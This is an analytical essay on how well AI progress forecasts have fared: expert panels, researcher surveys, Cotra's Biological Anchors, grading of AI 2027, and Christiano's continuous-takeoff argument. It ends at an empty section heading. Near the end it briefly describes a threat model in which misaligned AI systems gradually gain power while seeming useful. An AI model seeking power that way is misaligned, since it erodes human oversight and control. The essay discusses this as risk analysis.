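The AI Digest's readers chose to take part, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute recruited prominent people for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began in June 2025 with 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It gets new questions every month. Its first working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reported that most of the forecasts fell far short of what company leaders were warning about.

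Many of these forecasts have also been too low so far. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared this and other forecasts with the outcomes. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had not expected a score as high as 94% until about 2030.

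The panel did no better on hard programming problems. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, it forecast the best score on the hard part of the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. Both figures need caution because the test is tiny. A reader commented under the institute's article that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that the leading models before it had already solved three between them. One lucky solution moves the score by almost seven points. Still, the median expert's forecast was the equivalent of about two solved problems in 2026 and five by the end of 2030.

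The longest 80% time horizon nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast while the survey was still open. On April 20, 2026, it was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this was on track.

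Forecasters' errors outside the benchmarks were also mostly underestimates. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, they had passed $100 billion in July.

### What published researchers expected

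AI researchers made the largest forecasting error, measured in years. In December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About a tenth replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts had a sample of 1,580, and it published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

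One question was when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, a list published in 2000 with a $1 million prize for each problem. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the listed problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts did better in the late summer of 2025, when *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help solve one. Their median was 60% by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but few people who give 60% by 2040 expect a solution the following year.

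The researchers have some excuse. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, notes that the survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. These people would have known more about what was coming. The respondents also put machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people at 2042, twelve years before their 2054 date for the mathematical result, which suggests that the later date partly reflects how the survey asked its questions.

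That date for human-level machines moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If each group had made full use of the evidence, the next revision should have been about as likely to be later as earlier. Three moves in one direction suggest that researchers have been slow to adjust, but two of the moves were small. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, puts that shift at 13 years. The revisions also don't prove the older dates wrong, since nobody has yet built a machine that meets the definition.

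### Why the forecasts were low

Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many had not extrapolated from the trend in existing scores. They wrote that the benchmark looked hard and then gave a number, but it isn't clear how they chose it. Others reasonably but wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny it would bring.

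The skill a benchmark demands is weak evidence of how soon a machine will have that skill. FrontierMath was rightly called hard, since its problems take specialists hours or days, but AI scores on it rose from 2% to 94% in under two years. Todd made a subtler version of the same mistake. He expected a wide gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having a new idea, so even a high FrontierMath score would not have led him to expect a famous open problem to be solved soon afterward. A similar mistake may also explain the 2054 date. Armstrong and Sotala had argued that nobody can predict when an insight will come. That is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but not to make the middle of the range late.

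A more reasonable error was to expect a fast trend to slow down. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew if that would last. Todd often placed his forecasts about halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. This is normally good practice because unusual runs tend to end, but the faster trend continued.

LEAP's time-horizon answers seem to reflect the same expectation. A rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, the pace METR had originally measured and models had since exceeded. Eight hours is another 1.2 doublings, so at that pace an eight-hour horizon would arrive around September 2027. The median expert gave even odds of it arriving by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person, but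 the gap is large. The experts had apparently assumed the old pace for 2026 and then a much slower one.

#### Percentage points and odds

Todd's other admitted mistake was about how to read a score. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and much bigger than going from 10% to 12%. This can't be exactly right at higher scores, because a model at 60% has no way to double its score. Odds avoid the problem. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or p/(1 − p). A score of 2% means 2 successes for every 98 failures. Doubling the odds gives 4 successes for every 98 failures, which is 4 out of 102, or 3.9%. The same step has very different effects on the score at other starting points:

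| Score before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Score after | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 to 98 | 4 to 98 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10 to 90 | 20 to 90 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 50 to 50 | 100 to 50 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 90 to 10 | 180 to 10 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Suppose a model's odds of answering a benchmark question correctly double every two months, starting from a score of 2%. After four months it scores 7.5%, and someone counting percentage points would conclude that the benchmark will last for years. But with the odds still doubling at the same rate, it scores 57% after a year and 95% after twenty months.

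FrontierMath scores roughly followed this path. The odds doubled five times as the score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, and another four and a half times as it rose to 94% in September 2026. The second stretch looks like a sudden burst in percentage points, but in odds it was only a little faster than the first. Forecasters who count in odds still have to decide which trend to extend, and the result depends heavily on the starting point, because o3 alone accounts for almost four of the first five doublings. A forecaster at the end of 2025 who measured the previous year's growth from 2% would have predicted 96% for the end of 2026. One who measured it from o3's 24% would have predicted 60%.

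### Misses in the other direction

The clearest overestimate of a benchmark score was on SWE-bench Verified, where respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast 88% and the result was 80.9%. They had good reasons to expect a high score, since companies work hard on this benchmark because they advertise it, o3 had already scored almost 72%, and scores often climb quickly from there. Epoch found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so the forecast was hardly absurd. But the miss was bigger than it looks, because points are harder to gain near the top of a scale. Measured in odds, this seven-point overestimate is about as large as the survey's thirteen-point underestimate on OSWorld, with each forecast off by about four-fifths of a doubling of the odds.

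The same respondents overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Some had forecast more than 5% because they thought AI would be taking a noticeable number of jobs by then.

AI company leaders have usually predicted advances too early. In December 2024, Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which it did not. Todd thinks the leaders' errors have been modest on the whole, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done quite well. But that range allows for delays of up to three times the predicted period, and if the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, something promised in three years could take nine.

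*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of an extremely fast takeoff, overestimated some developments and underestimated others. Its forecasters now estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described. It underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year. Like METR's trend, it overestimated the length of the tasks that AI handles reliably inside OpenAI. Naam blames the benchmarks behind such projections, which favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade.

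Earlier records are also more mixed. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk in 2023, revisited the 32 milestones for which 352 researchers had predicted dates in the 2016 survey and judged the predictions "just right" overall.

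Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He argues that the first has clearly come true, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. That is a fair question for people who promised early upheaval, but most forecasters didn't. Todd and most others on the panel correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue doesn't fit neatly into Hanania's division, because it measures what people will pay for AI in the real world, and nearly everyone underestimated it.

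### How many tests are these?

There are more than a dozen underestimates, but they are far from independent. Epoch notes that scores on its five benchmarks are correlated across models, perhaps because they all measure one underlying ability. A model that is better at mathematics is usually also better at programming and able to do longer tasks. If progress sped up once, in 2024, that would be enough to explain the misses on the Olympiad, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problem, and probably much of the miss on revenue. The MATH, MMLU and QuALITY misses came mostly from an earlier surprise, the rapid improvement of language models after the tournament closed.

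On this count there were two big surprises, both in the same direction. That would happen half the time by chance, so it is weak evidence that people have a lasting tendency to underestimate AI. The Metaculus tournament adds some support, but the 2016 survey is some evidence against it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even the resolved forecasts settle little, since participants who did well on the tournament's short-range questions did not hold consistently different views about the dangers of the coming century from those who did badly.

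A tally of errors taken before most deadlines have passed will also contain too many underestimates. A forecast that AI will reach some score by 2030 can be shown to be too low as soon as a model passes that score, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030. LEAP's median expert expects self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Given the record of such forecasts, this could well be an overestimate, but nobody can count it as one yet. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

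One unforeseen acceleration can explain why forecasts from 2022 or 2024 were too low, but the LEAP panelists who answered in the spring of 2026 had seen more than a year of the faster trend, and their time-horizon forecast still followed the old, slower one. Their broader views had moved only a little in nine months. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, where 8 is about as important as electricity, the experts who answered both times went from an average of 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, from November 2026, Zvi complained that forecasters who were then bringing their dates forward should have made much of that change months earlier. The reaction to o3 shows that people can also adjust too far. But Brooks expected people to learn from each machine what the next one would be like, and these panelists guessed too low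 even though every intermediate model was available to them.

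## How timeline models and surveys go wrong

If a forecaster gives only a number, readers can't find the mistake in it. A model that derives a date from stated assumptions can be just as wrong, but readers can examine those assumptions afterward to find the error. The best-known example is Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which put the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, in the early 2050s. That date has not passed, so nobody can prove it wrong yet. But by 2022 Cotra had moved her estimate to about 2040, and most people who still expect to wait until the 2050s think today's methods will hit a dead end, which is the opposite of what her report assumed.

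### From compute to a date

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post-mortem by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23. She used five guesses based on biology, one of them tied to the computing capacity of the human brain, and gave each a weight. She then projected the growth of effective compute to find the year it would reach the requirement.

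The part of effective compute that comes from better methods is harder to measure than the rest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same ability. If the new method needs a third of the compute, 10^23 operations with it are equivalent to 3 × 10^23 with the old one.

Suppose the requirement is G times the compute of the largest training run so far. If actual compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, the wait in years is log G / log(c × a).

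Most of what critics found strange about Cotra's model has held up. AI did improve mainly through larger amounts of compute, and Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Like Brooks, she assumed gradual progress. In her model, effective compute rises by a steady factor and ability follows, though she treated the chance of a breakthrough separately. She was wrong about the pace, mostly because she assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year. Later estimates put the figure at about 200%, which means tripling each year.

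Take a requirement ten billion times GPT-3's compute, or 10^33 operations, and let spending and hardware together multiply compute by 3.6 a year:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 14.9 |
| 1.7 times | 6.1 times | 12.7 |
| 3 times | 10.8 times | 9.7 |

That one number moves the date from about 2035 to about 2030, counting from 2020. The delay grows with the gap, so for a requirement of 10^38 the two answers would be 22 years and 15 years. This change still doesn't explain the whole difference from the 2050s. The table credits Cotra with the measured compute growth of 3.6 times a year, and she had left out that companies would also lengthen each training run. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that correcting both inputs in a later model of the same family, by the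 researcher Tom Davidson, moves its date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The table includes a middle row because of how Cotra arrived at the 30%. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-labeling networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not at a transformative system that didn't exist yet.

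Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the study. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, with the obvious efficiency gains already made, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the study alone would have given 12.7 years in the example. Roughly two of the five years of error came from Cotra's adjustment, which seemed sensible but went in the wrong direction.

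A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered a less flattering explanation: perhaps social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance, and if the figure for algorithms had been better, Cotra would have changed some other input to keep the date respectable. Nobody can rule this out, and if it were true, we would expect an adjustment toward later dates. However, Cotra said that there was "massive room for judgment" in that step and that many readers would want to change it, which would be odd to volunteer if the number had been chosen to protect a conclusion.

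For the biological guesses, Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, based partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. As Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Even at 30% a year, algorithms improve 190-fold in twenty years, so the same answer can't be right for both dates. This flaw matters less than the growth rate, because getting the requirement wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by four and a half years at Cotra's growth rate and by three at the measured one.

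The figure of 3 is also open to dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that nearly agree, with the compute needed for a given result halving every six to eight months. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found an improvement of 16 to 60 times a year. Those figures measure how much less compute a later model needs to match an ability that an earlier model already had, which is easier than pushing the frontier. Putting them into the same formula would therefore be a misuse, and would close the ten-billion-fold gap in four to six years. A forecaster who wants one number for algorithmic progress still has to decide which kind of progress to count, and the choice can change the forecast by several years.

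Two cruder forecasts made with this method look closer than Cotra's, which casts some doubt on the value of elaborate models. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, compared computers with the brain's operations per second and expected human-level AI in the late 2020s. Neither has changed his date since. The method doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though. Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, which proved wrong, and in 1999 he moved his date to 2040. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates may also turn out to be too early.

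### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI systems taking over coding in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence about a year later. The year in the title was a tentative estimate, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Eli Lifland explained in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the story by a year or two would have been a lot of work.

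In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their team's forecasts against events. For each numerical forecast, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means that progress kept up and 50% means that it was half as fast. Their overall figure was 65%, and in July they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%.

A single percentage for the pace of progress obscures differences between predictions and depends on how they are averaged. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace implied by the team's model, but at only 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, because the graph contained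 an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories of prediction, which gives 58% to 66%. Over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take 41 months at 58% and 29 months at 84%, a difference of about a year from the choice of average alone.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centers, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The scenario depends above all on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the team itself estimated that the gain there was only 17% of what they had predicted. The reply was that revenue, a real-world measure, had since overtaken the scenario. That answers only part of the objection, because revenue does not drive the scenario's events. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted the shortfall, which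 arose mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Then in November 2026, the research speedup appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. Estimates of this speedup, the most important number in the forecast, are among the least stable because nobody can measure it well.

### Dates that move back and forth

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of each man's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task:

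| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers reported the latest change as a retreat from 2027, but they compared the year the team had once considered most likely with a new median. The most likely single year can be 2027 even if the event will probably come after 2029, because the rest of the probability is spread thinly over decades. Measured the same way, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by two to three years since publication and Lifland's by three or four.

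Most of that delay came from changes to the model and its assumptions rather than from new data. In December 2025, the team replaced its old model, and with Lifland's inputs the median path reached a superhuman coder (AI that outperforms a company's best programmers, quickly and in many copies) in December 2031 instead of January 2027. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research along the way. The old model had overestimated this speedup because it ignored that improvements get harder to find and because it had a bug. Another two years came from expecting compute and staff to grow more slowly and from counting the compute that experiments use. The clearest piece of new data, 80% time horizons that had grown more slowly than expected, accounted for about seven months.

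The revision is worrying, even though it wasn't an overreaction to data, because the earlier date had depended on mistakes that people outside the team could find without new evidence. Lifland had suspected that the model contained errors he couldn't identify, so he set his own median two years later than the model's.

The 2026 revisions all moved the dates earlier instead. About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole programming staff, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut two inputs: the doubling time of the time horizon, from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

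A simplified calculation shows the separate effects of the faster doubling time and the lower target. It assumes a starting 80% horizon of 1.5 hours and 2,000 working hours in a year. Reaching a three-year horizon then takes twelve doublings, or 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year reduces the 48 months to 42. Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier because he expects the doublings to speed up. Without that speedup, his December model gave 2034. The faster doubling time came from measurements, but he lowered the target because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In December he had wondered whether the required horizon was as short as one month or as long as a hundred years.

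In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to avoid this problem by also extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. But estimates of the current speedup differ. Anthropic's employees put it at about four times, which would move the date to the autumn of 2027. A METR experiment found as little as 1.04 times, which would move it to the spring of 2030, though METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

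Estimates based on time horizons, programmer speedups and revenue gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same person chose the inputs for all three. Kokotajlo's median was now November 2027 and Lifland's January 2030. These forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, so they are not strictly comparable with the forecasts made in January.

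Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself was responsible for a 1.7-fold speedup. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now thought that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030.

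#### Sound updating or overreaction

Changing a forecast this often is not by itself a sign of bad forecasting, though it invites mockery. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance of none before October 2070. Anyone that uncertain should expect good evidence to move their median by years. The dates also move unevenly. As a member of the AI Futures Project told a reader, evidence for an earlier date tends to make a forecast more confident, while evidence for a later date spreads it over more years.

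The pattern of the moves is more worrying, for the same reason as the steadily earlier dates in the surveys of researchers. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row between January 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times in a row. It moved later even though progress was speeding up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 135 days in 2025, down from about 185 the year before. He was still disappointed, because he had thought a much larger jump was possible, and Kokotajlo moved his date to the end of 2029 after talking to him. Moving later was reasonable for someone who had expected even faster progress. But the conversation also shows how much these forecasters rely on one another, so when several of them change their dates at once, it is weaker evidence than it seems.

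Some of the movement in forecasts is noise. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. He then looked at his numbers again, having learned nothing new about AI, and found that he was close to Lifland on both milestones.

The November change is the hardest to judge. Suppose a forecaster had given a 15% chance that AI would replace the best researchers by the end of 2027 and now gives 50%. The odds have moved from 15:85 to even, so the new evidence would have to be almost six times as likely if the milestone is coming by then as if it isn't. If the 1.7 figure is correct, that ratio is easy to believe, because the old model gave such a large speedup so little chance. But METR's range for the total speedup starts at 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the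 year, so a speedup of 1.3 would be little surprise. As with Biological Anchors, a great deal depends on one number, and this time outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who wrote that METR's report, with Anthropic's redactions, "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

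METR's findings justified moving the date earlier, but a single, partly redacted estimate is too little evidence for "probably in 2027", especially when one of the team's own simple extrapolations gives mid-2028. Zvi also put the chance for 2027 somewhat below half and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. Naam would go further and discount the whole exercise until forecasters build their models on records of real work.

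### Two survey questions, sixty-nine years apart

Surveying many experts avoids dependence on one person's inputs, but the answers depend on the question. The 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers was for unaided machines that outperform people at every task. The same survey asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains part of this gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. Deployment can take decades, as Brooks has long argued, but the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, which depends on what machines could do. A job is made up of tasks, so a machine that is better than people at every task could do every job. On that reading, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks,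 yet the researchers as a group put it 69 years later. Some may have read "automatable" loosely and thought about laws, customers and unions. Others probably pictured a test score for the tasks question and a nurse or a plumber for the occupations question, and found the latter harder to imagine. The survey did not ask how long deployment will take, so 2116 is a poor guide to that.

Survey answers can change with the form of the question, even when the milestone stays the same. A survey can name a year and ask for the probability that machines will have reached the milestone by then, or name a probability and ask for the year. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both, but such changes in framing can shift the median by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the 13-year move between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That move is still informative because both surveys asked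 about the milestone in the same way. A reader can learn very little from comparing medians from differently worded surveys.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116, while the date for machines better than people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The first shift is much larger in years, but the two are almost identical as shares of the remaining wait. The wait for full automation fell by 35%, from 142 years to 93, and the wait for machines better at every task fell by 37%, from 38 years to 24. Researchers seem to have cut both waits by about a third after a year of ChatGPT, without noticing that the two dates could not both be right.

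Better wording would not make everyone agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. In August, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland were using the same model and the same definition of an automated coder, but Kokotajlo was 90% sure of having one by April 2030, while Lifland gave even odds of having one by January 2030.

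## The case for a gradual sequence of machines

People can disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive and still agree that slightly weaker machines will come first. Even *AI 2027* is compatible with that view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that reaching human-level AI soon doesn't imply a sudden leap to far more capable systems. Brooks supported the claim of a gradual sequence mainly with illustrations, and Paul Christiano gave a fuller argument five months after Brooks's essay.

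### Why a slightly worse machine should come first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If a laboratory can build an extremely capable AI in a given year, someone could probably have built a somewhat less capable one the year before. Plenty of people would want to, because the weaker AI would speed up economic growth and add to military power almost as much as the better one. So somebody builds the weaker AI first, and it transforms the world before the better one exists.

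The argument holds only if many people are trying to improve the technology. If nobody is working on some feature, that feature can change very quickly once somebody starts. Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Christiano argues that AI companies won't miss such an easy gain for years, because they are all looking for ways to make their products more useful.

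The argument also depends on the worse version being worth nearly as much, and this is the premise most open to attack. Yudkowsky thinks that general intelligence could be like a bridge, which is worth nothing if it reaches only 95% of the way across a river. Christiano thinks that AI will be useful well before it is complete, but by Alexander's account he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

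The economist Robin Hanson defended a gradual view in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky. Alexander describes Hanson as expecting something like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries. Inventors built on earlier inventions, using gears in the steam engine and the steam engine in the railroad, and the world changed completely, but not at any single moment. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. That now looks unlikely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, but progress could still accumulate from small inventions even if brain copying isn't one of them.

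*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why accumulation makes progress smooth. Nearly every technology combines many smaller inventions, and it usually works tolerably well without some of them. Suppose twenty inventions each make a machine 20% better. Together they make it about 38 times as good. A competitor with nineteen of them has a machine 83% as good, and one with only fifteen has a machine 40% as good. Each invention may be sudden, but the total rises in small steps. Brooks gave no reason why isolated breakthroughs might not add up to a sudden arrival. One reason, on this account, is that no single idea contributes much of the total.

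Guns improved gradually. Early ones were worse than crossbows. The 15th-century arquebus did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and then rifles followed. Progress isn't gradual when a technology doesn't work at all until every part is in place, or when so few people are working on it that one group can make several breakthroughs before anyone else makes one. Both were partly true of powered flight. There are few intermediate machines between a glider and an airplane, and very few people were trying to build an airplane when the Wright brothers worked out the wings, engine and controls in quick succession.

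### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and over eight years before it doubles over two. Output now takes about 25 years to double, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%.

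A takeoff can count as slow by this test and still be extremely fast. Suppose the growth rate doubled every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and 192%. Output would multiply by 2.2 over the four years from 6% to 48%, so the takeoff would count as slow, even though it would take only six years to go from ordinary growth to a year in which output nearly triples. If the growth rate instead quadrupled every year, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%, the takeoff would count as fast, because output would rise by only 76% in the four years before the 192% year.

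The word "slow" has caused a lot of confusion. Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for one lasting months or years, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. Christiano expected a gap of years between AI that could produce growth of perhaps 50% a year and AI that could produce 100%, so his "slow" takeoff is closer to Bostrom's "moderate" one. Many people now call Christiano's version "continuous".

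Despite its name, slow takeoff as Christiano meant it is also roughly a prediction that AI will matter sooner. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has already made the economy unrecognizable by the year before the first incredibly powerful AI, while in a fast one the economy that year may look much as it does today. Other things being equal, powerful AI should also arrive sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker machines will have helped with the research. Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research slightly at first, then modestly, and only later dramatically. But other things may not be equal, since someone who expects a fast takeoff may think that powerful AI is easy to build, and so expect it soon.

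World output is an awkward measure for this purpose. Suppose that AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half alone. The basket then costs 55% of what it did, so the same money buys 1.8 baskets. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys just under two. These would be very different machines, but world output would be nearly the same. The test also could not have failed yet, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years.

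### Where Christiano parts from Brooks

Brooks and Christiano agree that weaker machines come first, but they disagree about how quickly those machines will change the economy. Brooks allows more than fifty years for a new technology to reshape it. Christiano expects AI to transform it within years, and long before the most capable machines exist. At 50% growth a year, world output would rise seventeenfold in seven years. People would then have far more evidence that something was happening than Brooks's argument requires, but they would also have much less time to respond.

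Christiano also doesn't conclude that people will be safe. In a passage quoted in *will ai undergo discontinuous progress*, the philosopher Will MacAskill describes Christiano's disaster scenario as one without any explosion, in which AI systems somewhat out of line with human interests gradually gain more and more power. Brooks's grumpy machines would at least give people a warning, but these systems may be useful and pleasant throughout, which would give people a reason to hand them a little more power each time.

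Alexander sees advantages and disadvantages in a slow takeoff. People would have time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to involve governments. But the outcome would depend on competition among many companies and countries, and nobody would be in a good position to steer it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than the alternatives. That could easily be true even if such a takeoff is unsafe, since a sudden leap to superintelligence is about the most dangerous alternative anyone has proposed.

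### Sudden jumps in older technologies

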